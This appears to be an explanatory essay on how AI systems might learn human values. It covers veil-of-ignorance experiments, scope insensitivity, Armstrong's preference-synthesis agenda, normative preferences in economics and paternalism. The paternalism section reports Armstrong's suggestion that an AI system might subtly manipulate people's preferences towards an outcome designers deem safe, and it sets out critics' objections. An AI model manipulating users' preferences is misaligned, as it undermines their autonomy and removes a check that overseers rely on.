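If self-interest shapes what people sincerely think is fair, a designer can try asking them before they know what would benefit them. The philosopher John Rawls proposed a thought experiment like this, the veil of ignorance, in which people choose a society's principles without knowing their own place in it. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* connects his idea to psychological research on deliberate ignorance.

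Flatmates can do something similar by agreeing how to divide the rent before they draw lots for the rooms, when none of them knows which rule would favour them. After the draw, someone with the small room may sincerely think that rent should depend on floor area, while someone with the large room may find an equal split more natural.

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea in five studies with 2,508 people. Each participant harvested trees for a bonus in a group of four, where some players' fields had many more trees than others. The other three players were computer programs, although most participants thought they were people. An AI assistant could either help the players in the poorest fields or maximize the total harvest by helping those in the richest. Some participants chose the assistant's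 principle before they knew which field they had, and the rest chose afterwards.

The table shows how much choosing without this knowledge raised the odds of picking the principle that helped the worst-off:

| Study | Version | People recruited | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Written description of the game | 239 | 9.3 |
| 2 | Same, with more people | 890 | 2.6 |
| 3 | Game played in real time | 891 | 2.2 |
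| 4 | Participants knew the others were programs | 253 | 4.5 |
| 5 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | 235 | No significant difference |

If 40% of people who knew their field had chosen to help the worst-off, multiplying the odds by 2.6 would raise the share to 63%. The first study's estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 37.6), so the two large studies are a better guide.

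Weidinger and colleagues then gave each participant a new field at random and asked them to choose again. They were most interested in people whose first choice had helped them but would now help someone else. In study 2, among people in this position who had first chosen to help the worst-off, 66% of those who hadn't known their field repeated their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known it. Among those who had first chosen the largest harvest, the figures were 29% without that knowledge and 33% with it.

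The gap between 66% and 30% could exist even if the veil changed no one's mind. People who knew they had a poor field could choose to help the worst-off out of self-interest, which then gave them a reason to switch once they got a rich one. People who didn't know their field had no such reason for their first choice, so more of them probably believed in the principle. The veil is still useful to a designer, who wants answers that don't depend on what each person stands to gain. The second choice was hypothetical, though, so people gave up nothing by sticking to a principle.

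People's reasons for their choices are less clear. In study 1, 51% of the variation in choices made behind the veil was accounted for by whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice, and 6.5% by their attitude to risk. But they gave their explanations after choosing, and someone who has just chosen to help the worst-off is likely to describe that as fair. In study 4, people favoured the worst-off even though they knew the other players were programs that could not benefit.

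Study 5 suggests that the wording matters too. The full label for one principle mentioned "the players who are most disadvantaged", which may have helped people understand the choice or may have hinted at the kinder answer. With only 235 participants, the study could also have missed a real effect.

The experiment can't separate sincere bias from open selfishness, because people who knew their field could have picked the principle that benefited them more without thinking it fair. The veil addresses both by hiding the information they depend on. Hiding it is much harder outside an experiment, where people already know whether they are rich or ill. The veil also suits only some questions. A group can use it to choose a principle for an AI that serves all of them, but Ana's assistant has to learn what Ana wants, and much of that depends on the circumstances a veil would hide.

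## What makes a departure a bias and not a value

Every correction so far has depended on a judgment about which part of an answer was the mistake. Ana's assistant treated her preference for the first flat on a list as an error, and Horter and colleagues treated the popular answer to the Linda problem as one. Few people would object to either judgment. In other cases, people can agree on everything a respondent said and did and still disagree about whether she made a mistake.

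Suppose Marta says she would give €80 to save 2,000 seabirds from an oil spill. On another day, she says she would give €88 to save 200,000. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity. Her first answer implies 4 cents a bird, which would make saving 200,000 birds worth €8,000 to her, not the €88 she stated. An assistant that manages her donations needs to know which figure to use. If a gift of €500 would save 200,000 birds, it is well worth making if the right figure is €8,000, but not if it is €88.

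### Five standards for error

Marta's two answers are consistent. She gives more for more birds, and she may value each bird after the first 2,000 about a thousandth as much as the earlier ones. Her answers would conflict if she also agreed to give €80 to a second fund for another 2,000 birds, then to a third, until she had paid €8,000 to a hundred funds. The same 200,000 birds would then be worth either €88 or €8,000 to her, depending on how they were divided among funds. She would have to change at least one of her answers to be consistent, but consistency alone doesn't determine which one.

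Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) discuss an experiment on coffee mugs in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. Students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who were given the mug first and could then sell it valued it at $7.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as much, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

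Marta could settle the matter herself by reflecting on it. If the assistant showed her both answers, she might raise her second answer, or explain that she sets aside about €80 for wildlife and never meant to put a price on a bird. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* supports looking beyond people's first thoughts, because someone who would revise a definition of their values after more discussion would not want an AI system to hold them to the original for a million years. But Marta's conclusion may depend on whether she talks first to a friend who works in conservation or to one who worries about her rent, and it is unclear how long she should reflect.

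More information would help Marta if she had misread a number or thought that 2,000 birds were the whole species, but it might not change how she responds to what she knows. Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and a memory containing every published fact, but is otherwise like an ordinary man called Joe. Joe is more likely to choose cream cake when it is prominent on a cafeteria counter. They ask whether the cake's position would stop mattering to SuperReasoner, and it is hard to see why it must. Likewise, a perfectly informed Marta might still picture a single oil-soaked bird, however many birds were at stake.

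Experts can say what saving 200,000 birds would do for the species, but not how much Marta cares. Some economists would give experts a larger role. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker (2001), whose proposal Infante and colleagues discuss, consider a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has the patient's earlier answers to hypothetical questions about health risks. Bleichrodt and colleagues would fit prospect theory to those answers, then remove the extra weight on small risks and the aversion to losses, because they regard expected utility theory as the right standard for such choices.

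The same correction would change how Ana's assistant handles the risk that her landlord sells the flat. She would pay about €38 to avoid a 1% chance of losing €1,000, by the earlier formulas. That figure would fall to about €5 if the assistant used the true probability instead of the weight she gives it. She may be misjudging a small risk, or a year without worry may be worth €38 to her.

A designer could also rely on what people generally consider a mistake in one another. Most people who saw Marta's answers side by side would probably say the second was too low. Yet many of them might answer much as she did if they saw only one number, so their judgment also depends on how someone asks. *Ethics is not geometry* suggests calling a heuristic a bias if it pushes answers in the same direction across many domains. But it predicts that in many cases we won't be able to say whether a heuristic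 is a bias or a preference.

Misreading a number counts as a bias under any of these standards. In harder cases the standards can give different results, and a designer who picks one is making a normative assumption.

### Armstrong's programme

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the theorem showing that such assumptions are necessary, later proposed a detailed set of them. His research agenda aims to combine a person's conflicting preferences into a single utility function, another name for a value function.

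The agenda begins with partial preferences, which are comparisons that people make in their own mental models by varying one thing and holding the rest fixed, such as wishing to be rich rather than poor. Armstrong defines them as the raw material of a person's values, and accepts that this definition is a choice. The theorem does not apply to this definition because it concerns behaviour, and people who behave identically can have different thoughts. The difficulty is finding out what people think. Armstrong considers stated preferences good evidence when a person is likely to be truthful about them.

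Because a question can create a preference, he would rely on short hypothetical questions that don't lead people through a long argument. He would also give less weight to answers about very unfamiliar situations, such as a world in which plants were conscious.

The system then groups similar partial preferences, extends them to situations the person has not considered, and puts them on a common scale. It adds them together, weighted by how strongly the person holds them. Preferences about one's own preferences, which Armstrong calls meta-preferences, raise or lower these weights. He suggests a different rule for preferences about what kind of person to be, so that gains elsewhere cannot easily make up for a serious loss on one of these preferences.

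Suppose Marta has two partial preferences about the 200,000 birds. One is that every bird counts equally, which favours giving €8,000. The other is that gifts should be modest, which favours €80 and has nine times the weight. If the loss on each preference grows with the square of the distance from its favoured amount, the best compromise is

(8,000 + 9 × 80) / 10 = €872

If she also wishes that her giving did more good, and this doubles the weight on the first preference, the compromise becomes

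(2 × 8,000 + 9 × 80) / 11 = €1,520

The calculation doesn't require anyone to label either preference a bias. If Marta wants to be free of bias, she has some idea of what a bias is, and the system can use that idea to decide which preferences to discount.

Armstrong treats false beliefs separately. If someone wants to date a particular person because they expect it to make them happy and respected, the system records the desires for happiness and respect. If the expectation is wrong, the system steers them away from the relationship. The system does not correct bad values, so a selfish person's preferences produce a selfish utility function.

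Armstrong also does not ask people to reflect until all their preferences and meta-preferences agree, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, he argued that people can reach this state easily by having very simple preferences, and that the push towards simplicity risks losing things they care about. He still wants to end up with a utility function because he thinks it is more stable. In his view, people whose preferences do not fit a utility function lose value pointlessly, and the pressure to avoid such losses will move them towards one anyway.

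Armstrong considers gaps in people's preferences harder to deal with than contradictions. For example, an elected leader who starts acting in authoritarian ways partly fits people's idea of a tyrant and partly their idea of normal democratic politics, so they may not yet have a preference about what to do. *Why we need a theory of human values* adds that in extreme situations, people's statements, actions and regrets could all conflict, and choosing between them would require a definition of human values. Armstrong later worked on how an AI system could extend its concepts to unfamiliar cases. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) gives the example of deciding whether a novel combination of sausage and bread is a hot dog.

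Rohin Shah, who led the work on learning biases from data, was sceptical of the agenda. In the Alignment Newsletter, he agreed with Charlie Steiner's criticisms that machine learning tends to work best with large, general models, whereas the agenda relies on many hand-designed parts, and that nobody knows how to make an AI system's concepts match a person's. Shah also thought that finding a utility function an AI could safely optimise was neither necessary nor sufficient for alignment. He preferred approaches that were more tractable than an agenda that aimed to solve at least five major open problems in philosophy. Armstrong argued in the interview that anyone who achieves real alignment will have had to solve almost all of these problems, directly or indirectly.

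Armstrong had also argued that even a rough approximation of the utility function would prevent disasters. He reasoned that a highly intelligent AI system would not end all human contact to spare people pain, because it would see, as people can, that almost nobody wants this. In discussion of the agenda, he was asked how the system's intelligence could help if designers wrote the synthesis procedure separately. He replied that designers would define the ideal result and the system would find ways to approximate it. Asked how anyone could be confident in the definition, he pointed to the arguments in the rest of the agenda and said that more research was needed. His argument about preventing disasters depends on having a good definition, because a clever system could approximate a bad one very well.

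### Normative preferences in economics

Economists who advise on pensions or health care also have to decide when to trust people's choices. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, distinguish revealed preferences from normative preferences, which represent a person's actual interests. They give five warning signs that the two may differ:

- The person passively accepted a default.
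- The options were complicated.
- The person had little experience of the consequences.
- Someone was marketing one of the options.
- The costs and benefits came at different times.

Defaults can have large effects. At four companies, 25% to 43% of new employees were in the retirement savings plan after six months when they had to sign up, compared with 86% to 96% when they were enrolled automatically and could opt out. For at least half of employees, being in the plan is therefore weak evidence of whether they want to save.

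One of these warnings applies to Marta's answers, because she has no experience of what saving a bird is worth to her. Her assistant therefore has a reason to distrust both answers, but no figure to use instead.

Researchers can get a figure through what Beshears and colleagues call structural estimation. They fit a model of behaviour that includes people's mistakes, then use normative axioms to decide which parts of the fitted model represent people's interests. Suppose an investment reduces well-being by 4 units and returns 6 units one period later, and someone gives all future well-being half the weight of present well-being. When the person plans ahead, both amounts lie in the future, so the investment seems worth ½ × 6 − ½ × 4 = 1. When the time comes to invest, only the return is still in the future, so the investment seems worth ½ × 6 − 4 = −1, and the person backs out.

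Researchers need an axiom to call this a mistake. One such axiom is that well-being counts equally whenever it occurs. Under that axiom, the investment is worth 6 − 4 = 2, and backing out is an error.

Such axioms can have large consequences. Households' saving decisions imply that they discount the future by about 5% a year. The Stern report on climate change instead used 0.1%, on the grounds that future generations matter as much as our own and that only the chance of human extinction justifies discounting them. A benefit of €100 in a century is worth about 76 cents today at 5%, and about €90 at 0.1%.

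Bernheim and Rangel (2009) try to make fewer assumptions. As Infante and colleagues describe the method, a planner separates the options from conditions that should not matter, such as where food sits on a counter. One option then ranks above another only if the person's choices favour it under all those conditions. Suppose someone values a mug at $3.12 when choosing and $7.12 when selling. The method concludes that they prefer the mug to any amount below $3.12 and prefer any amount above $7.12 to the mug. It does not rank the mug against amounts in between.

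Bernheim and Rangel suggest reducing the ambiguity by discarding choices made under conditions that impair people's ability to pay attention, process information or act on their decisions. They then keep only the rankings that none of the remaining choices contradict.

If Marta would also pay €80 to each of a hundred funds, the method gives no ranking for any gift between €88 and €8,000, including the €500 one. Her assistant still has to decide, and under Lazzati and Metelli's rule of minimising the largest possible loss, it should give the money, because giving could waste at most €412 and refusing could lose up to €7,500. But this conclusion depends on keeping the €8,000 figure. To discard it, the assistant would need a reason to think that the hundred small requests impaired her judgement and the single large number did not.

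### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues use the term "preference purification" for attempts to reconstruct what people would have chosen if they had reasoned without error. They argue that many of these attempts rest on an assumption that nobody defends.

Economists who purify preferences usually say they are respecting people's own judgements about what is good for them. The purified preferences therefore have to exist, at least potentially, in people's minds. They also have to be the same in every context, or they would be no more useful to a planner than people's actual choices. So people must be able to reason in a way that would produce consistent preferences if nothing interfered. Infante and colleagues object that economists describe this reasoning only by listing the flaws it lacks. In effect, these economists picture a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell,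 and explain the psychology of the shell but not of the agent.

The respondent models described earlier have a similar structure. When Ana's assistant models her answer as a value plus a bonus for being listed first, it assumes that removing the bonus leaves something she values. That is plausible for the order in which two flats are listed, but less so when someone forms a preference while answering, because there may be no earlier preference for the question to distort.

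The objection does not apply to every mistake. If two companies supply identical electricity, a customer who picks the more expensive one has made a mistake, because the options can be ranked by price, whatever anyone's opinion. Snacks have no such ranking. In an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, workers chose free snacks for delivery a week later, and chose unhealthy ones more often if they decided in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier. When they chose seems irrelevant to what they should eat next week, but we cannot infer from that whether an apple or a Mars bar is the rational choice.

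The philosopher Daniel Hausman defends a form of purification. He defines a preference as a person's ranking of options after considering everything they think relevant. On this view, preferences are more like judgements than feelings, so people can be mistaken about them. Consistency follows partly from what it means to compare things, because if x is better than y overall, and y is better than z, x must be better than z. Hausman treats preferences as evidence about what is good for people, and denies that satisfying them is the same as well-being. The evidence is weaker where psychologists have found that people tend to err. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge in *‘On the Econ within’*, their reply to his comments, that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticise.

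*The Econ within or the Econ above* offers another defence. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. If purified preferences are the ones that would fit together, there is no need to find a rational agent inside anyone's head. This answers the psychological objection, but Marta could make her attitudes fit together at either €88 or €8,000, so her assistant would still need a reason to choose between them.

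Sugden would change the aim. In *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage*, Collins describes Sugden's attempt to replace the utilitarian basis of economics with a contractarian one, which looks for arrangements people could agree to for their mutual benefit. Hausman reads the critics as saying that policies should make it easier for people to choose, instead of trying to satisfy purified preferences. An assistant could follow this advice by showing Marta several projects and letting her pick, but that is less helpful if she has asked it to choose for her.

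### Preferences without their reasons

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that even accurate preferences are a poor substitute for values. A preference ranks one option above another but leaves out the reason, and a system that does not know a person's reasons is unlikely to predict what they would endorse in a new situation.

Marta's reasons could also determine whether she has made a mistake. If she gives because she wants a species to survive, the number of birds should matter a lot, and her second answer is probably too low. If she gives because she thinks everyone should contribute something after an oil spill, the number hardly matters and her answers make sense. Her assistant can't tell from the two figures which reason she has, so it would have to ask her or infer it from other evidence.

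Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by each relevant value, weighs the evaluations against each other where possible, and then decides. The second stage may leave some options unranked. For example, someone might not be able to say whether it is better to stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty or move to a country with material security but no political freedom. A utility function has to rank one option above the other or treat them as equal. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues built systems that learn each value separately but still combine the scores into one total.

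This conflicts with Armstrong's reason for wanting a utility function. The usual argument is that people without one can lose out through a series of trades. Someone who cannot rank the two countries might give up the secure one for the democracy, and then the democracy for a slightly poorer version of the secure one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people can avoid this by refusing any option worse than one they have already turned down. If so, an AI system could leave some of a person's preferences incomplete without exposing that person to exploitation.

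They also propose resource rationality as a standard for recognising errors. It treats many apparent biases as sensible uses of limited time and mental effort. Nobody can picture 200,000 birds, so Marta may picture one and base both answers on it. A system using this standard would give more weight to the answers she gives after thinking longer. If extra time raised her second figure but not her first, that would be evidence that her original second figure came from a mental shortcut.

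Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that resource rationality can help systems infer people's values where a preference for simplicity fails. Resource rationality assumes that people pursue their values reasonably well within their limits. This is also a normative assumption, but it is more specific than assuming that people are roughly rational, and psychologists can test the mental shortcuts it predicts. Those tests cannot show, however, that Marta's slower answer should count for more.

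Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to aim not for preferences but for standards that suit their roles, such as the ideal of a good assistant, and that the people affected agree on. A good human assistant who noticed Marta's two answers would probably mention them to her. People may find it easier to agree on that than on what a bird is worth, though they could still disagree about what the assistant should do if she didn't care.

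### Who may correct whom

Recognising a mistake does not automatically give a designer the right to correct it. Coyne argues that this depends on whether annotators are extending the designers' judgement, providing evidence or exercising authority. Suppose a developer asks 1,000 people how a chatbot should compare a project that saves 2,000 birds with one that saves 200,000, and most of them rate the two projects almost equally:

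| What the answers are for | What would make them wrong | Whether the developer may overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the developer's judgement | The developer would have answered differently | Yes, freely |
| Providing evidence about a fact, such as which project does more for the species | The fact is otherwise | Yes, with better evidence |
| Providing evidence about what the public thinks | They misrepresent public opinion | Only to represent the public more accurately |
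| Exercising authority for the public | No outside standard, within reasonable limits | No |

If the developer wants to know what the public thinks, insensitivity to the number of birds may be a true finding. Correcting for it would then make the data less accurate, even if everyone would be wiser to think differently.

Coyne thinks annotators can acquire authority if they are a random or representative group and the designers agree to be bound by their decisions. Being hired by a company is not enough. Few projects meet both conditions. The annotators for OpenAI's InstructGPT model, for example, applied the judgement of the researchers who trained it. Those researchers said "we are aligning to our preferences", and when choosing annotators they tended to reject people who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

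Coyne warns that a company may claim its chatbot reflects independent or public judgement while its own staff decide which judgements count. The company would then seem to have handed others the responsibility for harms it still controls. If the company is open that the chatbot extends its own judgement, it is at least clear who is responsible.

A single developer may need annotators in several roles. Coyne would let companies decide a chatbot's tone, but would use evidence about community standards to judge what is offensive. Questions about the right dose of a medicine need factual evidence, while politically controversial questions need a representative group with the authority to decide them.

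Unlike an annotator, Marta is deciding what to do with her own money. Her assistant can treat what she says about how many birds a project will save as evidence and check it, but it should defer to her on how much she wants to give, even if its designers would give more.

### Paternalism

Thoma (2020) notes that economists who rely on people's preferences can claim to be humble about what is good for others. That humility is harder to maintain when people's choices change with the context, because someone else must then decide which choices count.

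Calling a choice a mistake can make overriding it seem more acceptable. Infante and colleagues give the example of a parent who limits how much chocolate a two-year-old eats. The child wants the chocolate and will enjoy it, so the wish is not a mistake, and the parent is openly putting the child's health first. A policymaker who overrides an adult's choice is doing something similar, but calling the choice an error makes the override look more like helping the adult get what they wanted. An AI developer who labels an answer "biased" also makes it easier to justify overriding that answer, and so needs evidence that the person who gave it would recognise the error.

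Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler argue that some paternalism is unavoidable. A cafeteria director has to decide where to put the food, and customers' choices depend partly on where it is. Sunstein and Thaler conclude that the director should arrange the food to make customers better off by the customers' own judgement. Infante and colleagues point out that this argument starts by assuming customers have no settled preferences about the food, but then requires them to have a settled judgement for the director to follow.

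An assistant has to list flats or charities in some order, so it cannot entirely avoid influencing people. But having to choose an order does not entitle it to change what someone says they want.

In his research agenda, Armstrong expects people to object when a machine tells them what they really prefer, even if they would otherwise have accepted the result. He suggests involving them in constructing the utility function. More worryingly, he also says that if designers were confident the result was safe, they might want the AI system to manipulate people's preferences subtly towards it. A reader of the agenda replied that people who discovered this would trust the system less, and asked why they should not be free to change the result. Manipulation would also remove a check on the system's work, because approval that the system produced is not evidence that it understood people.

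Another critic argued that the agenda was not paternalistic enough, because if there are moral truths, letting people with bad meta-preferences determine their own values could lead to a terrible outcome. Armstrong replied that in such cases he would give more weight to people's ordinary preferences than to their meta-preferences. He would then also be overruling part of what they want.

A less intrusive option is for Marta's assistant to show her both answers, explain that they imply 4 cents for each of the first 2,000 birds and almost nothing for the rest, and ask whether she wants to change either figure. If she says she wants to give €88, it should give €88. The assistant cannot consult her about every inconsistency, so it will sometimes have to correct her answers without asking. It should record those corrections where she can read and reverse them.
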